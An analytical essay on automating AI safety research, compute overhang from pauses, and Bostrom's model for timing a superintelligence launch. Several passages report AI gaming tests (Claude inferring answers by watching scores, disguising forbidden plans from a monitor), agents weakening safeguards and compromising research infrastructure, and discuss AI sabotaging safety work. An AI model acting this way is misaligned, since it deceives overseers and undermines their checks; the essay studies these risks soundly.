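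Claude also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which they had proposed any, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while Claude's method was the best of roughly 150 it tried. Claude still cost much less, at about $4 an hour excluding the computers used for training, while each researcher received $150.

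Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to the plan of having each generation of models make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They didn't test whether such improvements survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that agents usually get.

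Both experiments used problems with a clear score. They are good evidence that AI can already speed up safety research on such problems, and that finding a remedy is no longer the slow part when a good test exists. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is shifting to designing tests. An alignment failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so Claude would have no score to improve.

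### Mistakes that look like good research

Answers to many safety questions can't be scored, and AI might get them wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that this could ruin the plan even if the AI doesn't want to sabotage it. At each generation, researchers need to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They have to infer this from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how far each result applies to a more powerful system.

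Combining the evidence is especially difficult. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a blind spot, perhaps because the same AI designed them, and that this accounts for half of each test's misses. Then each test still misses 10% of the time, as its designers reported, but all three fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as the assumption of independence implies.

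People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes will be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AI also makes mistakes that wouldn't occur to a human reviewer, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for deception. And being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, whereas a mistaken safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

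AI's work can require a lot of checking, even in mathematics. The day after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians have clear rules for finding a wrong sign, but safety researchers have none for deciding whether an honesty test on a small model provides any evidence about a superintelligence.

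One reply is to give AI only the safety work that people or computers can check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks could measure whether a method worked, so nobody had to trust Claude's opinion. People would choose the tests, AI would search for remedies, and people would refine the best ones. This approach is useful now, but people would still have to make the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and the number of those judgements will grow as AI produces more research.

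The other reply is to train AI to be reliable on questions whose answers people can't check. Developers could train it on questions whose answers they can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to the others, or have AI systems break a difficult question into parts that people can check. Anthropic suggests that better methods for learning from a weak supervisor, the subject of the April experiment, could help. Bowkis and colleagues consider both approaches promising but unfinished. Breaking up a question doesn't solve the problem of the three tests, because a person could check each test, find nothing wrong and still overlook the blind spot that all three share.

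Small chances of error also add up over generations. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of ten assessments will do so. The plan relies on each system being only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can still understand it. Faster capabilities research makes that harder, unless developers stop for an assessment more often.

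### Cheating and deliberate sabotage

An AI might also do safety research badly on purpose. If it wanted its successors to share its goals, it could ignore evidence that they were unsafe or recommend a training method that it knew would fail. This is less of a risk in capabilities research, because such an AI would have less reason to sabotage it and people would easily notice a slower or weaker model.

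AI has already cheated in both experiments, apparently to get better scores rather than to weaken safety. In April, one copy of Claude worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching its score. Another noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and Claude found new ones after they tried to block the old ones.

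Chen and colleagues used one monitor to read Claude's code before each run and another to read its records afterwards. The second found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these were attempts to get a higher score by chance by resubmitting the same method, but in eight cases Claude tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating method became a reported result. That is reassuring about this experiment, but the monitors may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues say Claude was not trying hard to avoid detection.

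Outside an experiment, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an October incident report from the company covered by EconoTimes.

AI can still be useful for safety research despite these problems. The commenter who expected capabilities research to face longer tests also thought roughly human-level AI had a good chance of not plotting against its developers. Even if it is plotting, monitoring may still let people get some honest work out of it, especially where they can test the result on data that the AI can't reach. But, as with a model that monitors itself, someone who distrusts an AI needs outside evidence that its successor is safe, such as tests designed by other people or by an AI with a different origin.

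### How to help safety research go first

Like Forethought, Wehner would rather speed up protective work than slow everything else, since outsiders can do much of it on their own. Researchers could publish their failed experiments so that AI can train on them, and write detailed proposals so that an AI has less to invent. They could also start building software for running safety experiments now, so that each new model can start work on the day it arrives. Companies could use each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities.

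He would most like researchers to build the tools themselves, since they would quickly find out what goes wrong. But software for running safety experiments may run capabilities experiments just as well, and a company in a race has a strong reason to use it that way. Collections of newly discovered alignment failures, with realistic tests for each, are less useful for capabilities research. They would also give automated researchers something to work on, and companies could afford to try many remedies at $4 an hour.

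## Reaching advanced AI early so that progress stays gradual

Each generation of AI can help make the next one safe only if the steps between them stay small. Some people at AI companies have argued that building AGI soon would keep them small. If developers build it soon, they will need most of the computing power they can get, leaving little to speed up further progress. If they wait ten years, there will be far more and better chips, and whoever builds AGI first could improve on it very quickly.

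Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He considered whether AGI would come soon or late and whether the takeoff after it would be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" (quoted from the copy in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*), where a timeline is the time left until AGI. Altman argued that if AGI came soon, developers could coordinate more easily and the hardware overhang would be smaller, and that a slow takeoff would give people time to study the safety problem in practice and adapt.

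Defenders of the argument concede that a late, slow takeoff would be even better than an early, slow one, because it would give people more time before the takeoff and as much time during it. They claim only that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. To illustrate, suppose the chances of catastrophe are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 10% | 25% |
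| AGI late | 7% | 20% |

AGI is safer if it arrives late, whether takeoff is slow or fast. But if AGI soon has an 80% chance of a slow takeoff, its total risk is 13%, and if AGI late has only a 40% chance, its total risk is 14.8%. Waiting is better if it leaves the chance of a slow takeoff above about 54%. So the argument for reaching AGI early holds only if waiting makes a slow takeoff much less likely.

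The argument also depends on time during the takeoff being worth more than time before it. Someone who gives up a year now to gain six months later breaks even only if each of those later months is worth two months now. That's plausible for safety research, because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on, and for regulation, because legislators tend to respond to things they can see. It is much less plausible for work that simply takes years, such as replacing old hospital computers or cleaning indoor air.

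### How much a pause would store up

Suppose governments stop developers from training more capable models for a while and then let them resume. In the meantime, a dollar buys more computing power each year, and researchers find algorithms that need less of it. If both trends continue, the first training run after the pause can be larger, in effect, by this factor:

jump on resuming = (yearly hardware gain × yearly algorithmic gain)^(years paused)

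As an illustration, if algorithmic research yields a 6-fold gain each year and other progress yields a 1.4-fold gain, the combined gain over a two-year pause is 8.4 squared, or about 70-fold. If the pause also stops algorithmic research, the gain is 1.4 squared, or about 2-fold.

Measured values are close to these. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. They measured how much computing power alone raises ability by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same methods, then credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. Three families of models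 gave very different answers, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. Over two years, the central figures give a jump of 2.2 times if algorithms stop improving and 80 times if they don't.

Both results depend on developers returning with the same budget, but budgets have been rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than chips are improving. If developers returned with the budgets they would have had anyway, the jump would be 900-fold (30 squared).

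A model's measured ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so these factors are less alarming than they sound. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, multiplying computing power by a factor of k adds 0.168 × ln(k), while the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. Dividing the gain from each jump by 0.55 and multiplying by 12 converts it into months of ordinary progress.

| What keeps growing during a two-year pause | Jump | Equivalent progress |
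|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 2.2× | 3 months |
| Performance per dollar, algorithms | 80× | 16 months |
| Performance per dollar, algorithms, budgets | 900× | 25 months |

The last row comes to about two years, as expected, because developers would then have everything they would have had without a pause. The first row shows why it matters whether a pause also stops algorithmic research. A pause that let this research continue would hold progress back for two years and could then release sixteen months of it at once, while a pause that stopped it would store up very little.

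The algorithmic gain is the least certain number here. The safety report gives a range of two to six times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5, which would make the middle row's jump about 27 times instead of 80. The gains also come unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer behind today's language models. A two-year pause might not include any change close to that size, but it could.

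Algorithms also might not improve at their usual rate during a pause. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and some methods show their full advantage only in very large models, which nobody would be allowed to train. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon. But a ban on only the largest training runs would free many chips for smaller experiments.

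### Whether developers would use it all at once

The formula gives the most that developers could do on the first day. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, describes two extremes for a developer that resumes work after a pause. It could jump to where it would have been without the pause, or continue at the old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects something in between. Developers learn from each increase in scale, so a very large training run would go better if they had done one a tenth of the size a year before.

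Funding and construction times also slow the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger computing projects take longer to complete, and that investors who are unsure of the returns won't fund everything at once. These delays matter less if companies built the data centres during the pause.

A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly. That could happen if a court struck it down, or if a government became alarmed by a rival's progress and lifted it. Lawmakers worried about this could raise a training limit a little each year instead of giving it an expiry date.

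AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* to see whether other technologies had caught up to their earlier trend after a pause. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963. During that time engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get them, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

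AI Impacts suggests several reasons why technologies rarely catch up after a ban. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them under strict rules. A ban also drives away investors and talented staff. It reduces demand for the technology's main input too, which slows improvement of that input. This effect would probably be larger for AI than for record-breaking cars. The makers of those cars bought hardly any jet engines, so aircraft makers kept improving the engines regardless, but AI developers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips.

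One reader replied to AI Impacts that AI may be different because computing power is its main constraint, and computing power will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. How true this is now depends on what the pause covers. If governments banned the use of AI, chip orders would collapse. If they banned only the training of more capable models, millions of customers would still want the existing ones, and chip makers would still have good reason to expand. A pause on training alone is easier to imagine, and it would leave a larger overhang.

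### Few competitors, able to agree

The argument's other premises are about the companies building AI. In 2023, only a handful could build leading models. All were Western, and most said they took the dangers seriously. Advanced AI also needed so many chips that it was easy to see who was building it. Over time, more companies might catch up, or staff might leave to found new ones, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

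The fear that many developers would compete at the frontier was a weaker reason to build advanced AI early than it seemed, because rising costs have kept most newcomers out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reported in May 2026 that a leading model cost billions of dollars to develop and that only five companies had been able to spend that much. It put OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, with Chinese developers perhaps eight months behind.

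But a few rivals can still race. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another, or a little over four months of progress. A company that stopped for half a year could expect to lose its lead.

OpenAI's essay accepted that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures", and suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to deal with climate change later. The comparison is harsh, but the plan does have a weak point, because companies benefit from hurrying now and the plan becomes safe only if they later give up some of that benefit.

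Siegler (2026) wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, although several leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test frontier models. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing", or moderating how fast frontier AI advances, but said he still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable.

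The forecaster Eli Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so American companies would need an international agreement. If the lead is eight months, they can slow down by at most eight months before they fall behind. Early coordination among a few Western companies would still gain some time, but far less than the years Lifland wants.

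### What gradual progress gives people

The benefits of small steps, such as learning from early mishaps while the stakes are low, don't depend on whether AGI comes early. OpenAI adds in its essay that a gradual transition gives people time to see for themselves what AI systems do and to put regulation in place.

Gradual change can also give warning that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues simulated progress suddenly doubling in speed and found that their method could usually detect the change within two or three months. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so a government could reasonably treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a speedup.

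People have to act on the warnings that gradual progress provides, though, and small steps make that harder in some ways. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They knew which event to worry about and when it would happen. A series of slightly better AI models has no single event like that. Suppose a company approves any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the last one. Every release looks reasonable, but after 25 of them the newest model could be nearly eleven times as dangerous as the first. Each uneventful release also makes the people who issue warnings look alarmist, and by the time they are right, businesses may depend on AI too heavily to give it up.

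Gradual progress can also be very fast. An Astral Codex Ten post compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but not safe to ski down. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress has no jumps, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes far better than people within another year.

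Much of that speed arises because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, developers train the first AGI for four months and then use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. If doubling the efficiency of AI software takes four million researcher-years by then, the copies could do it in a few weeks, provided they can divide up the work. They may often have to wait for experiments or new chips, but Davidson's model allows for this and still produces an explosive speed-up except under fairly extreme assumptions.

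Reaching AGI early doesn't remove one kind of overhang, which arises because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about eight. By that estimate, the training chips alone could run about 1,250 copies.

### How the argument has fared since 2023

Altman hoped that developing AI quickly would keep the overhang small, but he may have underestimated how much successful AI would increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI's figures for spending on AI chips add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, but they did so about a decade earlier,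 largely because products such as ChatGPT showed them what they could buy. If AI companies had moved more slowly, there would probably have been fewer chips.

The premise has held up well in one respect, because few of these chips are idle. Second Thoughts describes a shortage in which AI companies rationed their services and rents for four-year-old chips rose sharply. That leaves less room for a sudden increase in computing power than there was in 2022. But a company could run many more automated researchers by taking chips away from its customers, so a shortage of chips for sale doesn't rule out a sudden increase in the computing power a company uses for its own research.

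The takeoff does not look slow, either. AI progress has sped up since 2024, and METR thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 and 2026 had agents writing and editing whole files. Together, these gradual changes sped up the research.

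People disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will stay closer to linear, because adding agents and chips brings more waste and repetition. METR's findings at Anthropic fit the first view somewhat better.

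A later takeoff might have been faster still, so the past three years can't refute Altman's comparison. But they do weaken it, because both the chips and the pace of research have grown the way he feared they would if developers waited. Hurrying uses up spare capacity harmlessly while AI is too weak to do much damage, but once AI is helping to build its successors, hurrying shortens the period the argument was meant to lengthen.

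### Adoption may be slower than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people in this debate are focusing on the wrong speed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, persuading people to adopt those products, and reorganising work around them. They argue that AI affects society mostly in the later stages, which they expect to take decades however fast the methods improve.

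The main historical example of slow adoption is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working before they saw much benefit. AI has also been slow to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are costly, as in medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

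Faster models don't remove the obstacles to automating an economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among those that AI companies still have to overcome. The slow installation of software patches in 2026 is a good example of the delay such obstacles cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. By the summer of 2026, a team of bots had matched a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus' questions, which covered more than geopolitics. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. On their site AI as Normal Technology, they warn against changing one's mind about AI's whole course because of a single product. That is fair, but the gap in forecasting narrowed over more than a year.

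The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are a bigger problem for their view, because criminals took up AI faster than their victims installed defences. Slow adoption delays defences more than attacks when careful people take up AI more slowly than reckless people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. But AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else, and OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, before the rest of the economy had reorganised around AI. A legislature may well have decades to adapt to AI in schools and offices, but it has much less time to decide what AI companies may do with their models internally.

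## Moving fast, then pausing before launch: Bostrom's timing model

Altman wanted AGI early because he thought that would keep progress gradual. Another reason to hurry is that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Waiting probably makes superintelligence safer, but many people would die before it arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people alive today should want to wait.

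Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them. It can make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe.

Bostrom bases the calculations on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His earlier work mostly took an "impersonal" view, which also counts everyone who might live later. On that view, extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents all future generations. He has not abandoned the impersonal view, but he wanted to see what the person-affecting view implies.

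### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

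(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The figure depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The figure also depends on who would get the treatment. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours. If a tenth of humanity got it, the break-even risk would be 77%.

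Bostrom told another reader that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, and it leaves out the option of waiting.

### How long to wait

In the next version, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before launch, and safety research cuts the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the waits that give the highest life expectancy.

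| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait before launch is unnecessary when safety research is very fast, and often pointless when it is very slow. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the risk is 99% and research makes no progress at all, it is best never to launch.

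Bostrom then adds three things that people may care about. Some people value a year of life less the further off it is, so he applies a discount rate of 3% a year. People may also expect life after superintelligence to be better, so he makes each of those years worth twice as much. And most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so he uses a standard formula for risk aversion, in which a lifespan of length *x* has a value proportional to *x*^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which isn't enough to justify the coin toss.

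The next table adds these one at a time, starting from a risk of 50%. The waits are Bostrom's, and the break-even risks follow from his formulas.

| What people care about | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
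| Plus risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting alone cuts the break-even risk by more than half. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years now, while an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The long life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, so it no longer justifies a very large risk. The best wait changes much less, at least when safety research makes reasonable progress, staying between about 7 and 11 years in the third column.

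None of these waits makes the launch safe. With all three additions, people who wait 8.4 years still launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If safety research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the chance at launch is 48%.

### A simpler rule for when to launch

A simplified version, which isn't in Bostrom's paper, makes it easier to see where these results come from. Suppose that life after a safe launch would be so long that the years before it hardly count. People then want to maximise their chance of living to see a safe launch, which is

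e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))

where *t* is the wait in years, *m* is the background hazard (the yearly rate at which people die of other things), *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The first factor shrinks as people wait, and the second grows.

Write *p* for the risk that remains at time *t*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

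*kp* = *m*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *k*). If the risk is already lower, waiting doesn't help. Otherwise, the best wait is ln(*p*₀(*m* + *k*)/*m*)/*k* years.

With *m* at 0.025 and *k* at 0.1, people should launch when the risk falls to 20%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but the delay would forfeit 2.5% of an 80% chance of success, which is also two points. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine years to fall to 20%.

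The rule also gives the best wait in the earlier example of state risk and transition risk, where the danger of launching started at 10% and fell by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 16 years if the state risk is 0.2% a year, and zero if it is 2% a year.

### Whose lives count

Someone who cares only about people alive today would measure the background hazard as the chance that a person dies, while someone who cares about humanity's survival would use the much smaller chance that something other than AI kills everyone. Suppose that smaller chance is 0.1% a year, and that the risk from launching superintelligence today is 50%.

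| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Wait for people alive today (*m* = 0.025) | Wait for humanity's survival (*m* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 11 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years |
| 0.02 | None | 118 years |

In the last row, the same facts about AI justify launching today on one view and waiting more than a century on the other.

With *k* at 0.1, the nine-year wait gives an average person alive today a 64% chance of seeing a safe launch and gives humanity a 79% chance of surviving through the launch. Waiting 39 years lowers the person's chance to 37% and raises humanity's to 95%. Launching immediately gives both a 50% chance, so it is worse than waiting nine years by either measure.

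Bostrom surveys earlier models and explains that they mostly took the impersonal view. Binder's 2021 model has the same structure as the simplified rule and weighs background extinction risk against the risk of launching. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that the world may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster economic growth might then improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it added danger at first. Jones (2024) studied how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depended strongly on how quickly people stop valuing extra wealth, and people could tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduced mortality.

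Many of Bostrom's critics think he should have taken the impersonal view this time too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the calculations count only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing rather than what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does acknowledge that people who care about their grandchildren might want a later launch, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because younger people also care about their parents and grandparents. His calculation still doesn't include anyone's concern for people who haven't been born yet.

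Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. That trade seems well worth making for anyone who gives future people much weight.

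One objection in the same discussion was that, in the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous, but its survivors could have descendants, so someone who cares about future generations should think the gamble even worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results are the same. He added that his later models include more factors than this simple one. But the objection was about future generations, which those models still don't count.

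In his other replies, Bostrom said that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it deserves some weight and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but almost every government cares whether its country will have people in it in 200 years.

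Under the person-affecting view, the best launch time also depends on how long a person has left to live. Under the simplified rule, with the risk at 50% and *k* at 0.1, someone with ten years left should want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If extra years are worth little after about age 70, a later launch would be favoured, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise. He suspects that people who find it appealing are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove.

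Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told a reader with a similar worry that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that he expects the real decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are far from ideal. That prediction is probably right, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses.

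### Why pause late

So far the model has assumed that safety research reduces risk at a constant rate. Bostrom expects the rate to change once developers have a system that is ready to launch. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterwards they can study the system itself, watch how it behaves under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly, and use it to speed up their own work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers use up the easier improvements.

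Bostrom divides the time after AGI becomes possible into four stages. The rates below come from his first scenario, in which AGI is available immediately. The last column applies them to an initial risk of 50%.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
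| Very slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The first 1.3 years of a pause remove 24 percentage points of risk, and the next five years remove only six. With all his earlier additions included, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

These pauses all end exactly when a stage ends, because the sudden drop in the rate of progress makes further waiting unattractive. Bostrom chose the stage lengths to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. So the model supports a pause of 1.3 years much less well than it supports the general claim that people should wait while safety research is going unusually well and launch when it slows down.

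If people could also choose when AGI becomes possible, they would often want it sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of launching it today would be 50%, and research cuts that risk by 5% a year until it arrives. Bostrom calculates that it would be better for people alive today to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 20% if they waited the five years and then paused just as long. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The extra six points of risk are worth accepting for people alive today because about 12% of them would die during the five-year wait, but not for anyone focused on humanity's survival.

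Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, which depends on technical difficulty and competition between investors. He thinks company leaders and governments will have more control over the pause before launch, and that a small change in its length will matter more than a small change in the arrival date.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress. If safety research instead cuts the risk by 5% a year both before and after AGI becomes possible, the simplified rule gives a total wait of about eight years. If AGI were five years away, people would gain nothing by building it sooner, and they would want to wait another three years before launching it.

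In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude found remedies for known alignment failures within days, which gives some support to the idea of a burst. But having the finished system available may help much less with a danger nobody has noticed.

Keeping a finished system during a pause could also be dangerous. Bostrom puts all the risk from the system at the moment of launch, but OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure while in internal use. If holding the system back adds a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic theft or escape, the best pause under the simplified rule for an initial risk of 50% falls from 1.3 years to about nine months. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many small deployments rather than a single launch. He thinks the same considerations would still apply, but it would be harder to say when the pause should begin.

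Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that critics might compare a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, since grabbing too early or too late is painful. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to time such a pause. A company would have to race until AGI was possible, recognise that moment correctly, and then stop while its rivals were close behind. Bostrom replies to problems of this kind that people will have much better information by then and should adjust as they go, though they may have less time to use that information.

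### Medicine without superintelligence

Waiting has a serious downside in Bostrom's model because people keep dying at today's rate. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years of life from 40 to 80, the wait under the simplified rule would increase from nine years to 15.

Bostrom calculates how the best pause would change if mortality fell to its post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI became possible. With AGI available immediately and a risk of 50%, it would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need years of trials while AI could quickly make wars and biological attacks deadlier. If mortality doubled, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

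One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom calculates how a breakthrough against ageing would change his results but never estimates how likely one is. His main tables therefore assume that only superintelligence will extend life much. Other readers mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. If cryonics works, people who die during a long wait for superintelligence might still benefit from it.

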